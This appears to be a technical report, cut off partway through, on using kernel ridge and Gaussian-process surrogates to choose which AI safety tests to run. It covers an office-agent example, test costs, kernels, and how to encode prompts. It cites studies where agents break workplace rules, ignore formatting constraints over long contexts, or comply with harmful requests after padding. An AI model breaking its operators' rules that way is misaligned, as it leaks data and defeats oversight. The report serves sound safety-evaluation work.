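# Using kernel-ridge and Gaussian-process surrogates to choose which AI safety tests to run

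## What surrogate-guided testing is, and what it has to beat

Surrogate-guided testing is a way to choose which tests to run when each one is slow or costly. The tester runs a few, fits a quick-to-run statistical model to the results, and uses its predictions about the remaining tests to pick the next one. Statisticians call this model a surrogate because it stands in for the test. The method comes from engineering, where one computer simulation can take minutes or hours. Testers now also use it on aircraft vision systems, driving software and robots, and lately on large language models and agents (programs in which a language model carries out a whole task by itself, using tools such as a shell or a browser).

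### A running example

For example, an office agent's instructions might contain one rule, that it must never send customer records outside the company. The agent receives 1 to 200 background documents along with its task, and the tester wants to know whether reading them makes it break the rule. The tester chooses a number of documents, repeats the task 30 times with that many, and counts the attempts in which the agent sent a record outside the company.

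A *configuration* is the prompt, settings and scenario that together specify a test run. Only the number of documents varies here, so "87 documents" identifies a configuration. The *score* is the result of a run, from 0 for a pass to 1 for a clear failure. In this example, a run is 30 attempts at one configuration, and its score is the share of attempts that break the rule. Because 30 attempts are only a sample, the score varies around the true rate. If the agent really breaks the rule half the time, the score is typically off by about 0.09.

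The *failure threshold* is the lowest score that counts as a failure, say 0.5, and the *failure region* is the set of configurations whose true score is at or above it. The *candidate pool* is the list of configurations the tester may choose from, here the 200 possible document counts. The *operating distribution* describes how often each configuration is expected to occur in real use. If most users attach fewer than ten documents, a failure at 150 adds little to the overall failure rate. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for evaluating generative models, defines the failure region in the same way, as every input x with f(x) ≥ λ, where f is the score function and λ is the threshold.

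Real experiments come close to this example. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave 12 models a debugging job and eight formatting rules, then measured how well they followed the rules as the conversation grew, mostly with 30 trials per condition. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, so its score, the share of trials that broke the ban, rose from 0.27 to 0.67. Gamage estimates that the score crossed 0.5 at turn 10.6, but 30 trials at each of six depths left a 95% interval of 5.0 to 16.7, which covers more than half of the tested range of turns 5 to 25.

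More reading doesn't always make agents worse, so a tester can't just run the 200-document configuration and has to look in the middle of the range as well as at its ends. In Gamage's experiment, Gemma 4 31B showed almost no violations at any depth. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded agents' prompts with up to 200,000 tokens of extra text (a token is a word or part of one). GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate for harmful requests rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from near 80%.

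### What a run costs

The price of a test run varies enormously. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or under $2 each. Runs on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built for models to attack, cost far more. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest such network to date. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Zero Energy measures hacking ability rather than obedience to a rule, but any safety test that needs an agent to work for that long will cost a similar amount.

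The price of a test run depends mainly on the length of the task. According to The Decoder's report on AISI's research, an agent uses roughly thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert one minute, millions on a one-hour task, and billions on a one-week task. Cutting runs short doesn't solve the problem, because AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that limiting compute changes the capability being measured. Running fewer repetitions can help. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough, which saved 57% to 97% of the planned trials on public benchmarks. A tester could use a surrogate to choose which configurations to test and this tool to set the number of attempts for each.

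The number of configurations grows too fast for any such saving to offset. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents break workplace rules when they cannot otherwise finish the job. It used 97 scenarios, with the rule in one of two places or left out, and two variants of each version, for a total of 582 tasks. Testing 12 models with and without instructions to persist, plus a control condition, took 13,968 runs, with one attempt per combination. Instructions to persist raised violations of rules in internal documents from 32.2% to 43.6%, and raised the median input per run from 255,000 tokens to 934,000.

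With that kind of variety, the office agent's tests could combine 200 document counts, four kinds of text, two positions in the prompt and 97 scenarios, which makes 155,200 configurations. At the average price in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, running each configuration once would cost about $286,000 and running each 30 times would cost about $8.6 million, so nobody is going to run them all.

### The loop

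Surrogate-guided testing replaces the full sweep with a loop:

1. Run a few configurations, spread over the pool or drawn at random.
2. Fit the surrogate to their scores, which yields a predicted score for every configuration in the pool.
3. Rank the candidates with an acquisition rule, a formula that turns the predictions into one number per configuration.
4. Run the configuration at the top of the ranking.
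5. Refit the surrogate with the new score, and return to step 3 until the budget is gone.

This report covers two surrogates, kernel ridge regression and Gaussian processes. Both use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two configurations are. A Gaussian process also gives a standard deviation for each prediction, so the acquisition rule can favor configurations where the prediction is uncertain.

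As an invented example, suppose the office agent fails only between 120 and 129 documents, and the score rises gradually toward that range from either side. The first four runs, at 20, 70, 115 and 180 documents, score 0.03, 0.07, 0.40 and 0.10. The surrogate now predicts its highest scores around 115, so the next run uses 122 documents, and it scores 0.57. The search has taken five runs to find a failure region that fills a twentieth of the pool, and it succeeded because the score at 115 was already high. If the score had stayed flat at 0.05 right up to the edge of the region, the first four runs would have given no indication of where to look.

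The loop can also test systems that don't use language. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a neural network that detects runways from the air. Each configuration is a glide slope angle and a distance to the runway. A simulator draws the matching image, and the score is 1 if the network misses the runway and 0 if it finds it.

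### Where the idea comes from

In the early 1950s Danie Krige, a South African mining engineer, estimated the ore in untouched ground from nearby boreholes. Engineers still call Gaussian process regression *kriging* after him. In the 1980s statisticians applied the technique to computer experiments, using runs of a slow simulator in place of boreholes.

Reliability engineers then narrowed the question to where a simulated structure goes from holding to failing, and how likely it is to fail. *Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes* (Sorokin and Rao, 2023) lists the main methods that came out of this work. The expected feasibility function chooses the next run where the prediction is close to the failure threshold, relative to the prediction's standard deviation. Vazquez and Bect wrote a sequential algorithm specifically for estimating the probability of failure.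 Stepwise uncertainty reduction picks the run that should most reduce the uncertainty about that probability. Recent work on language models uses many of the same techniques, though a prompt is harder to use as an input than the thickness of a beam.

### Three goals that need different runs

"Finding failures" can mean several things, and the best next run depends on which one the tester has in mind.

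A tester who wants to find *any failure*, perhaps to show a developer that a problem exists, should run the tests that look most likely to fail and stop at the first failure. Engineers call this falsification. In the running example, finding any one of the ten counts from 120 to 129 is enough.

*Mapping the failure region* takes more runs. The tester needs some near 120 and 129 to locate the edges, where the outcome is most in doubt, and others far away in case a second region exists. Another run at 125 adds almost no information. A developer who plans to fix the problem by limiting the number of documents needs this map, because a single failing example doesn't show where a safe limit lies.

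*Estimating how often failures occur* requires knowing the operating distribution. If 2% of real sessions involve 120 to 129 documents, the failure rate is 2%, even though the region fills 5% of the pool. Runs should go where the score is uncertain and real use is heavy. Huang and colleagues estimate the average score over the test distribution, which differs from the share of use that falls in the failure region. A configuration in which the agent breaks the rule 30% of the time adds to the average score but, with a threshold of 0.5, does not count as a failure.

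Moss and colleagues argue that estimating the failure probability also accomplishes the other tasks, because the estimate requires building up a distribution of failures, including the most likely one. This is true, but a tester who needs only one example could stop at the first failure, while the estimate requires many more runs. Moss and colleagues' own algorithm uses separate acquisition rules for exploring, refining boundaries, and sampling the likely failures.

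### The random baseline

The alternative is to draw configurations from the pool at random. If the failure region holds a share p of the pool, each draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, (1 − p)^n must fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/p draws.

| Share of the pool that fails | Random runs for a 95% chance of a hit | Cost at $168 a run |
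|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $4,872 |
| 5% | 59 | $9,912 |
| 1% | 299 | $50,232 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $503,160 |

Whether a surrogate is worth using depends heavily on where the system falls in this table. Lee and colleagues found that, with instructions to persist, gpt-oss-120b broke rules in internal documents in 89.7% of tasks. Two random runs would almost certainly expose that, so no method could save much. GLM 5.3 broke them in 1.0% of tasks, or two out of 194. As models improve, testers move down the table, where a surrogate could save many runs.

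The formula assumes that every run inside the failure region produces a failure. If only half do, because the tester makes a single attempt instead of 30, p is in effect halved and the 59 runs become 119. In a small pool, the formula overestimates the number of runs needed, since the tester never needs to run the same configuration twice. If ten of 200 counts fail, 51 runs are enough.

A surrogate has the most room to save money when the goal is to estimate a failure rate, because random testing needs far more runs for that than for finding one failure. Sorokin and Rao give the example of a simulation that takes 10 minutes and fails once in 1,000 runs. If the true failure rate is p, the variance of the estimate from n random runs is p(1 − p)/n. Getting the standard deviation down to a tenth of the true rate therefore requires about 100,000 runs, which would take roughly two years if run one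 after another. Even at a failure rate of 1%, the same precision requires 9,900 runs, which at $168 each comes to about $1.7 million.

Random testing has two advantages, though, that a fair comparison has to count. The tester can start all 59 runs at once, whereas a loop that waits for each result before choosing the next run would need 38 days at 15.4 hours per run, although versions that choose several runs at a time reduce the wait. After 59 random runs without a failure, the tester can also say with 95% confidence that failures fill less than 5% of the pool. The tester can't say this after 59 clean runs chosen by a surrogate, because if the surrogate is wrong, all of them could have missed the part of the pool that fails.

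With only one setting to vary, an even grid is better than random sampling. Running every tenth document count takes 20 runs and cannot miss a block of ten failing counts in a row. But a grid becomes impractical as the number of settings grows, because trying 20 values for each of four settings takes 160,000 runs. The random baseline stays at 59 runs however many settings there are, as long as the failing share stays at 5%.

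To do better than 59 runs, a surrogate needs failures to be related to something it can measure, so that a high score at 115 documents is evidence about the result at 122. If the ten failing counts were scattered over the 200 with no pattern, no surrogate could improve on trying untested counts in random order, and the tester would need 51 runs.

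## Kernel ridge regression and Gaussian processes as cheap stand-ins for a test

In the invented example above, the kernel let a high score at 115 documents raise the prediction at 122. Kernel ridge regression and Gaussian processes use the kernel in the same way and, with matching settings, predict exactly the same scores. Only the Gaussian process also gives the standard deviation that most methods for choosing the next run need.

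### Kernels and the length-scale

The most common kernel is the squared-exponential one, which gives the similarity of two configurations x and x′ as

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Here d is the distance between x and x′, and ℓ is the length-scale. The signal variance s² describes how widely the tester expects scores to vary before seeing any results. If ℓ is 10 documents, a run at 115 documents strongly affects the prediction at 120 and has almost no effect at 150. If ℓ is 50 documents, the same run affects predictions over most of the pool. A later section covers how a badly chosen length-scale can hide failures.

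Matérn kernels allow rougher behavior. They come in a family, indexed by a smoothness number, and three members have simple formulas:

- Matérn 1/2: s² exp(−d/ℓ)
- Matérn 3/2: s² (1 + √3 d/ℓ) exp(−√3 d/ℓ)
- Matérn 5/2: s² (1 + √5 d/ℓ + 5d²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5 d/ℓ)

As the smoothness number grows without limit, the Matérn kernel turns into the squared-exponential one. With s² = 1, the values are:

| Distance in length-scales | Squared-exponential | Matérn 5/2 | Matérn 3/2 | Matérn 1/2 |
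|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The kernels differ most at short distances. Under Matérn 1/2, two configurations half a length-scale apart can easily have quite different scores, while the squared-exponential kernel makes that unlikely. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2018), a review of how the two surrogates relate, repeats the advice of a standard book on spatial statistics to "Use the Matérn model". Moss and colleagues chose Matérn 1/2 for their runway tests because it can capture more variation between neighboring points.

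Authors define the length-scale differently, so the same value can produce a different kernel when copied from one program to another. Kanagawa and colleagues write the squared-exponential kernel as exp(−d²/γ²), in which γ equals √2 times the ℓ used here. *Kernel Methods for Surrogate Modeling* (Santin and Haasdonk, 2019) uses exp(−γ²d²), so a larger γ makes the kernel narrower.

A similarity score k can serve as a kernel only if it is positive definite. This means that for any configurations x₁, …, xₙ and any numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is zero or more. Without this property, the variance formula below can give a negative number.

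### The kernel ridge prediction

Suppose the tester has run n configurations X = (x₁, …, xₙ) and obtained the scores y = (y₁, …, yₙ). Kernel ridge regression picks the function f that minimizes

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²

The first term is the average squared error. The second penalizes ‖f‖, a measure of f's size and roughness defined by the kernel. The constant λ sets how much accuracy at the tested configurations the tester will give up for a smoother curve.

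The search covers infinitely many functions, but the winner always has the form

f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ)

which is one kernel-shaped bump per run. To see why, split any candidate f into a part built from these bumps and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. The remainder is zero at every tested configuration, so it cannot improve the fit. It does add to ‖f‖, so the best f has no remainder.

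That leaves only the n numbers α to find. Let K be the n × n table of kernel values between tested configurations. The values of f at those configurations are Kα, and ‖f‖² is αᵀKα, so the quantity to minimize becomes

(1/n)‖Kα − y‖² + λαᵀKα

Setting its derivative to zero gives K(K + nλI)α = Ky, where I is the identity matrix. The choice α = (K + nλI)⁻¹y solves this equation. The predicted score at any configuration x is therefore

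f(x) = k(x, X)(K + nλI)⁻¹y

where k(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and each tested configuration.

### The same prediction from a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process reaches this formula through probability. Before any run, the tester models the unknown scores as random: at any finite set of configurations they follow a joint normal distribution with mean 0, and the kernel gives their covariances. Each measured score is the true score plus normal noise with variance σ². The measured scores and the true score at x then have a joint normal distribution too, and the textbook rule for conditioning one normal variable on others gives

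mean(x) = k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(X, x)

The Gaussian process posterior mean equals the kernel ridge prediction when σ² = nλ. Kimeldorf and Wahba published this equivalence in 1970. Kanagawa and colleagues explain it by noting that assuming noisy measurements also means assuming that the true scores vary more smoothly than the measured ones, and the ridge penalty enforces this smoothness.

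The factor n matters in a loop that adds runs one at a time. With 2 runs, λ = 0.005 corresponds to a noise variance of 0.01. If the tester keeps the same λ, the noise variance reaches 1 at 200 runs. The implied noise then has a standard deviation as large as the distance from a pass to a clear failure, so the surrogate will smooth away isolated failures. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, the extended successor to the 2018 review, note that λ should shrink in proportion to 1/n if the Gaussian-process model is right. Santin and Haasdonk leave out the 1/n in the first term, so their formula has λ where this one has nλ and doesn't need this correction.

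### A two-run example

The office agent scores 0.1 in a baseline run with no documents and 0.5 with 20 documents. One unit of input is 10 documents, so these runs are at inputs 0 and 2. The Gaussian process has a squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 1 and signal variance 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and a prior mean of 0. The tester wants to predict the score at 10 documents, which is input 1.

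1. The two tested inputs are 2 apart, so the kernel value between them is exp(−2) = 0.135. The matrix K + σ²I has 1.01 on the diagonal and 0.135 off it.
2. Input 1 is at distance 1 from both runs, so each kernel value in k(x, X) is exp(−0.5) = 0.607.
3. By symmetry both runs get the same weight, 0.607 / (1.01 + 0.135) = 0.530.
4. The prediction is 0.530 × (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.318.
5. The variance is 1 − 2 × 0.607 × 0.530 = 0.358, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.598.

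The prediction is slightly above 0.3, the average of the two scores, because the weights add up to 1.06. The standard deviation of 0.598 is very wide for a score between 0 and 1, mostly because the signal variance of 1 is too large for such a score. Multiplying both variances by the same number rescales the standard deviation without changing the prediction. With a signal variance of 0.0625 and a noise variance of 0.000625, the prediction at 10 documents is still 0.318, but the standard deviation is 0.150.

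At 50 documents, far from both runs, the surrogate predicts 0.005 with a standard deviation of 1.00. The prediction is low because the surrogate predicts close to its prior mean, here 0, wherever there are no runs nearby, so it isn't evidence of safety. If the tester sets the prior mean to 0.3, by subtracting 0.3 from the scores before fitting and adding it back to the predictions, the prediction at 50 documents becomes 0.303.

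### The variance does not depend on the scores

The variance formula uses the tested configurations, the kernel and the noise variance, but not the scores y. If the agent had scored 0.9 instead of 0.5 with 20 documents, the prediction at 10 documents would rise from 0.318 to 0.530, but the standard deviation would still be 0.598. As long as the kernel settings stay fixed, the standard deviation measures how close the tested configurations are to the one being predicted, regardless of the scores.

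The standard deviation doesn't depend on the scores unless the tester uses them to refit the kernel settings. With those settings fixed, a tester can calculate how much a batch of runs will reduce the standard deviation before running any of them. But the standard deviation then can't show where scores are erratic. A stretch of the pool where scores jump between 0.05 and 0.9 gets the same standard deviations as one where every score is 0.05, if the runs have the same spacing.

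Fitting usually means choosing the settings that make the observed scores most probable. The quantity to maximize is the log marginal likelihood:

−½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log|K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

The log marginal likelihood of a Gaussian process has one term that rewards a good fit and another that penalizes flexibility. Williams shows in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes* that it can have several peaks, each corresponding to a different interpretation of the data. For example, the same scores might come from a quickly varying function with little noise or a slowly varying one with a lot of noise.

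Early in a search there is also too little data to estimate the length-scale reliably. In the two-run example, the observed scores are only 18% more likely under a length-scale of 100 documents than under one so short that the runs are unrelated. A tester with a handful of runs is better off setting the length-scale from prior knowledge, or trying several, than trusting the fitted value.

### Substitutes for the standard deviation in kernel ridge

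Kernel ridge regression predicts 0.005 at 50 documents without an uncertainty estimate, so the tester can't distinguish a configuration that looks safe from one that nobody has examined. Ranking by predicted score alone makes this worse. In the two-run example, the untested count with the highest prediction is 19 documents, next to a run that the tester already has. The search would then keep choosing counts near that run, while the far end of the pool would still look safest.

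The simplest remedy is to compute the Gaussian-process variance with the same kernel and nλ as the noise variance. The formula needs the same inverted matrix as the prediction, so it costs little extra. It also has a meaning that doesn't rely on the normal distribution. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel-based Learning for Safe Control of Discrete-Time Unknown Systems under Incomplete Observations*, call its square root the power function P(x), and prove that the kernel ridge prediction is off by at most βP(x), where

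β = √(B² − yᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹y + 1)

The proof requires that ‖f‖ is at most B and that no measurement error exceeds √λ. Such a guarantee would be valuable in a safety case, but a tester cannot know B for an agent. Even with an optimistic B of 1, β is 1.32 in the two-run example, and the bound at 10 documents is 0.318 ± 0.79, which covers every possible score.

Bootstrap ensembles are a popular alternative. The tester draws n runs from the n available, with replacement, fits kernel ridge to the draw, repeats this many times and takes the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty. This has a serious flaw for choosing safety tests, because every fitted curve returns to the prior mean far from all the runs, so the spread is smallest where the data is thinnest. With two runs there are only four possible draws, and the spread across them is 0.11 at 10 documents and 0.002 at 50. The Gaussian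 process gives 0.598 and 1.00, so a tester who followed the bootstrap would wrongly explore 10 documents before 50.

Leave-one-out residuals measure something else, namely how badly the surrogate predicts a run when the fit excludes it. Refitting n times would be slow, but a shortcut gives all n residuals from one fit:

residualᵢ = αᵢ / [(K + nλI)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

The R code in *Routines for cross validation* computes this ratio. In the two-run example, α is (0.033, 0.491) and both diagonal entries of the inverse are 1.008, so the residuals are 0.033 and 0.487. A direct calculation confirms the second residual. From the baseline run alone, the surrogate predicts 0.135 × 0.1 / 1.01 = 0.013 at 20 documents, which is 0.487 below the actual score of 0.5.

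The residuals depend on the scores, so they can reveal regions where scores vary erratically, which the variance formula misses. But they exist only for configurations already run, so they can't rank untested ones on their own. Testers can sensibly combine the two by exploring with the Gaussian-process standard deviation and treating a cluster of large residuals as a reason to run more tests nearby or to question the kernel. The shortcut also keeps the kernel settings from the full fit, including the value of nλ. R-universe's *Leave-one-out cross-validation and error correction* warns that this biases the result, since the excluded run helped to choose those settings. Testers can also use the residuals to choose the settings that best predict excluded runs. Petit, Bect and colleagues (2021) study a family of such criteria.

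### Pass/fail results

*Gaussian Process Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, calls the method a "nearly unbeatable regression tool" for relatively smooth relationships with little noise. Safety test results are often noisy and don't vary smoothly. Many tests return only a pass or a failure instead of a score on a continuous scale.

The crudest solution is to enter passes as 0 and failures as 1 and treat the noise as normal. A single attempt at a configuration with failure rate p has variance p(1 − p), so a noise variance of up to 0.25 is appropriate. Predictions can fall below 0 or above 1, and the standard deviations are only rough. Still, the method has some theoretical support. Kanagawa and colleagues cite a proof that Gaussian-process regression can converge on the true function even when the noise isn't normal.

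Moss and colleagues keep predictions between 0 and 1 with a logit transform. They first move each result slightly inward, so that a pass becomes ε and a failure becomes 1 − ε. They then take the log-odds, divide by a steepness constant s, fit an ordinary Gaussian process to the results and convert its predictions back. With ε = 0.01 and s = 1, a pass becomes −4.6 and a failure +4.6. With a prior mean of 0, an untested region starts at a failure probability of 0.5. This is a better default for safety testing than fitting raw scores with the same prior mean, which would treat the region as a pass.

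The transform's value of ε is arbitrary, though, and changing it to 0.001 moves the two values out to ±6.9. The formulas that Moss and colleagues give also have no noise term, so the fitted curve passes through every result. That suits a simulator that always produces the same image from the same inputs. But for an agent that breaks the rule only in some attempts, one lucky pass would count as near-certain safety, so the tester should add a noise variance.

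A full Gaussian-process classifier models pass-or-fail results directly. It puts a Gaussian-process prior on a hidden function, converts the function's value into a failure probability, and treats each result as a draw with that probability. The exact regression formulas no longer apply, so software uses approximations such as the Laplace method or expectation propagation. In *Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation approximations for Gaussian latent variable models*, Vehtari, Mononen and colleagues (2014) study leave-one-out checks for models fitted in these ways. In a classifier, the standard deviation does depend on the results.

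If a test produces a numerical score, the tester should usually keep it rather than reduce it to pass or fail. In *An Active Learning Reliability Method for Systems with Partially Defined Performance Functions*, Sadeghi, Mueller and Redford (2022) compared surrogates on two small problems whose failure rates they could calculate exactly. A surrogate that used the numerical scores met the stopping rule after an average of 56 runs on one problem and 81 on the other. A classifier that learned only whether each run failed eventually mapped the failures almost as accurately, but it hadn't met the stopping rule on either problem after 150 steps. Such a classifier gets no information about how close a passing run came to failing, which is often the best clue to where a failure lies.

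### Averages of repeated runs

The office agent's score is the share of 30 attempts that break the rule, which is much closer to the kind of data a Gaussian process is designed for. Its noise variance is p(1 − p)/30, or 0.0083 at a true rate of 0.5 and 0.003 at a rate of 0.1. Since the noise differs between configurations, the tester can replace σ²I in the formulas with a diagonal matrix of each run's variance. Kanagawa and colleagues note that the theory allows this. A configuration with 100 attempts then has more influence on the fitted curve than one with 10.

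If a configuration produces no violations in 30 attempts, its estimated rate is 0, so the formula gives a noise variance of 0 and the surrogate fits the score as if it were exact. A simple fix is to add one imaginary violation and one imaginary pass when estimating the variance, which makes the rate 1/32 and the noise standard deviation about 0.03. A cleaner option is a binomial model, which uses the counts directly. The Gaussian-process package documented in *gp_loo* accepts the number of trials for each observation.

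### Runs that crash

Some runs return no score because the agent times out, the simulator crashes or the situation that the test measures never arises. Sadeghi and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car trying to join a main road, where the score is its distance from an approaching car after joining. If the car waits instead, there is no distance to measure.

Filling the gap with a fixed safe value creates an abrupt jump in the data. In one of the two test problems, the score is a cosine wave with a stretch missing from the middle. The failures lie in two narrow strips of about equal width, which together cover 3.7% of the range. With the fixed value filled in, the surrogate stopped after 20 runs on average and estimated the failure rate at 1.9%. Those figures, and its accuracy in classifying points, are what one would expect if it had found one strip and missed the other completely.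 Changing the filler value made no significant difference.

On the road-joining problem, the cliff caused the opposite trouble. The fitted length-scale became extremely short, so the standard deviations were large everywhere, and the search hadn't met its stopping rule after 150 steps.

Sadeghi and colleagues got better results with two Gaussian processes. The first, a classifier, predicts whether a configuration will return a score. The second predicts the score and is trained only on runs that returned one. The probability of failure is then the probability of getting a score times the probability that the score is failing. On the two test problems, this surrogate finished in 56 and 81 runs and estimated failure rates of 3.6% and 3.8%, against true rates of 3.7% and 3.8%. These are toy problems with one or two inputs, so the exact reduction in runs means little, but the damage from a filler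 value should appear wherever crashes have a sharp boundary.

Dropping crashed runs is risky in a loop too. If the surrogate has no record of a crash, its prediction and standard deviation at that configuration don't change, so the loop will choose the same configuration again. The tester also has to decide whether a crash is harmless. An agent that times out after sending half the customer records has failed the test and should get a score of 1.

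### Computing cost

Solving for α takes a number of steps proportional to n³, because K has a row and a column for every run. Moss and colleagues say this limits how thoroughly their method can explore in practice. Expensive tests stay far below that limit. With 300 runs, the calculation takes about 9 million multiplications, which a laptop finishes in milliseconds. Computing a standard deviation for each of the 155,200 configurations in the larger version of the office test takes about 14 billion, which a laptop finishes in seconds. The 300 runs themselves would take more than six months one after another if each took as long as a Zero Energy run.

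The computation becomes noticeably slower if the tester enters every attempt separately. Thirty attempts at each of 300 configurations make 9,000 rows, which take 27,000 times as much arithmetic as 300 rows at every step of the loop. The tester can instead enter the average of each configuration's 30 attempts, which gives exactly the same predictions if the noise is normal with a known variance.

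The number of settings in a configuration hardly affects the computing time, since the settings enter only through the distance d, but it does affect the quality of the predictions. The *Gaussian Processes* page in the manual for scikit-learn, a widely used software library, warns that the method loses efficiency beyond a few dozen input numbers. An embedding, the list of numbers that represents a prompt, typically has hundreds or thousands.

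## Turning prompts, settings and scenarios into inputs for a kernel

When only the number of documents varies, the distance d in the kernel is the difference between two counts. The larger version of the office test also varies the kind of text, its position in the prompt and the scenario, and none of these has a predefined distance. The tester has to define one, and that choice determines how much each result affects the predictions for other configurations.

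### Numeric settings

Suppose the tester varies the number of documents from 1 to 200 and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, from 0 to 1. In raw units, going from the lowest temperature to the highest counts the same as adding one document, so temperature would barely affect the kernel. The usual fix is to rescale every setting to run from 0 to 1.

It often makes sense to take the logarithm of a step limit or text length before passing it to the kernel. Going from 10 steps to 20 probably changes an agent's behavior far more than going from 500 to 510. The two changes are equal on the ordinary scale, but on a log scale the first is 35 times as large.

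Rescaling still treats the full range of each setting as equally important. A separate length-scale for each setting removes that assumption:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / 2ℓᵢ²)

If a setting hardly affects the score, fitting should give it a long length-scale, which in effect drops it from the kernel. This is called automatic relevance determination.

### Categorical settings

A simple way to compare the four kinds of text is to give two configurations a similarity of 1 if they use the same kind and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, if they don't. Many programs do this by giving each kind its own column, with a 1 for the kind in use and 0 elsewhere. Any two kinds are then √2 apart, and the squared-exponential kernel gives ρ = exp(−1/ℓ²), or 0.37 for a length-scale ℓ of 1. Numbering the kinds from 1 to 4 as a numeric setting would be a mistake, because the kernel would then treat kind 1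 as more like kind 2 than like kind 4.

The tester could also fit a separate similarity value for each pair of kinds. Four kinds of text make only six pairs, but 97 scenarios make 4,656 pairs, far too many to fit from a few hundred runs.

To cover several settings at once, the tester multiplies or adds their kernels. Both are valid because sums and products of positive-definite kernels are also positive definite. For example, suppose the length-scale is 10 documents, ρ is 0.4, and a single run with 115 emails scores 0.8. The tester wants to predict the score with 122 contracts.

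1. The counts are 7 apart, so their kernel value is exp(−49/200) = 0.783.
2. The kinds of text differ, so their kernel value is 0.4.
3. The product is 0.783 × 0.4 = 0.313.
4. With a noise variance of 0.01 and a prior mean of 0, the prediction is 0.313 / 1.01 × 0.8 = 0.25.

Adding the two kernels, and halving the sum so that a configuration still has a similarity of 1 with itself, gives quite different predictions from the same run:

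| Configuration | Prediction with the product | Prediction with the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 122 emails | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 122 contracts | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 20 emails | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 20 contracts | 0.00 | 0.16 |

With the sum, one bad result with emails raises the prediction for every number of emails, so each run informs many more predictions. A sum over all four settings of the office test has at most 200 + 4 + 2 + 97 = 303 effects to learn, compared with 155,200 scores, one for each combination of settings. But it assumes that switching from emails to contracts shifts the score by the same amount at every document count, so it can't represent a failure that occurs only with a long stack of emails. The product can represent that failure, but it needs runs near that combination to predict it. A sensible compromise is k₁ + k₂ + k₁k₂, which learns the broad effects from few runs and can also represent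 effects specific to a combination.

### Texts

A single ρ for all 97 scenarios would make a scenario about payroll as similar to one about invoices as to one about travel bookings. Embeddings let the tester do better, because a text encoder, the neural network that produces them, gives similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. People usually compare two embeddings by their cosine, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If every embedding has length 1, then d² = 2(1 − cosine), and the squared-exponential kernel becomes

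k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(1 − cosine)/ℓ²)

With s² = 1 and a length-scale of 0.5, two scenarios with a cosine of 0.9 have a similarity of 0.67, and two with a cosine of 0.5 have a similarity of 0.14. The tester can then multiply this kernel by the others or add it to them. The same method works for system prompts and, using an image encoder, for images.

### Why hundreds of dimensions are hard

Common text encoders produce between 384 and 3,072 numbers per text, and distances between points tend to be nearly equal in spaces with that many dimensions. If configurations are spread evenly through a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, nearly every pair is about 4.1 apart, give or take 0.24. With a length-scale of 1, the similarity at that distance is 0.0002. The surrogate then predicts the prior mean with the same large standard deviation almost everywhere, which gives the acquisition rule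 no basis for ranking candidates.

*High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with a single Gaussian process over the whole space. On many problems, the acquisition values became almost constant and the search came to resemble random sampling.

Longer length-scales help. Typical distances grow with the square root of the number of dimensions, so a length-scale that grows at the same rate keeps the similarities steady. In the 100-dimensional cube, a length-scale of 4 raises the typical similarity to 0.59. Ngo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such adjustments relieve much of the problem. However, using longer length-scales means assuming that the score changes slowly in every direction.

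Longer length-scales don't make up for a shortage of runs, though. Even a linear relationship between the encoder's 3,072 numbers and a score has 3,073 coefficients, which 300 runs can't determine. The problem is usually less severe in practice, because the texts in one pool tend to differ along far fewer than 3,072 directions.

### Fewer dimensions, or a length-scale for each

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the embeddings in the pool differ most and keeps the first few. It uses only the texts, so it requires no test runs. Huang and colleagues used it to reduce their embeddings to 16 dimensions in experiments with ProEval, their evaluation framework. However, the directions along which texts differ most may not be the ones that matter for failures.

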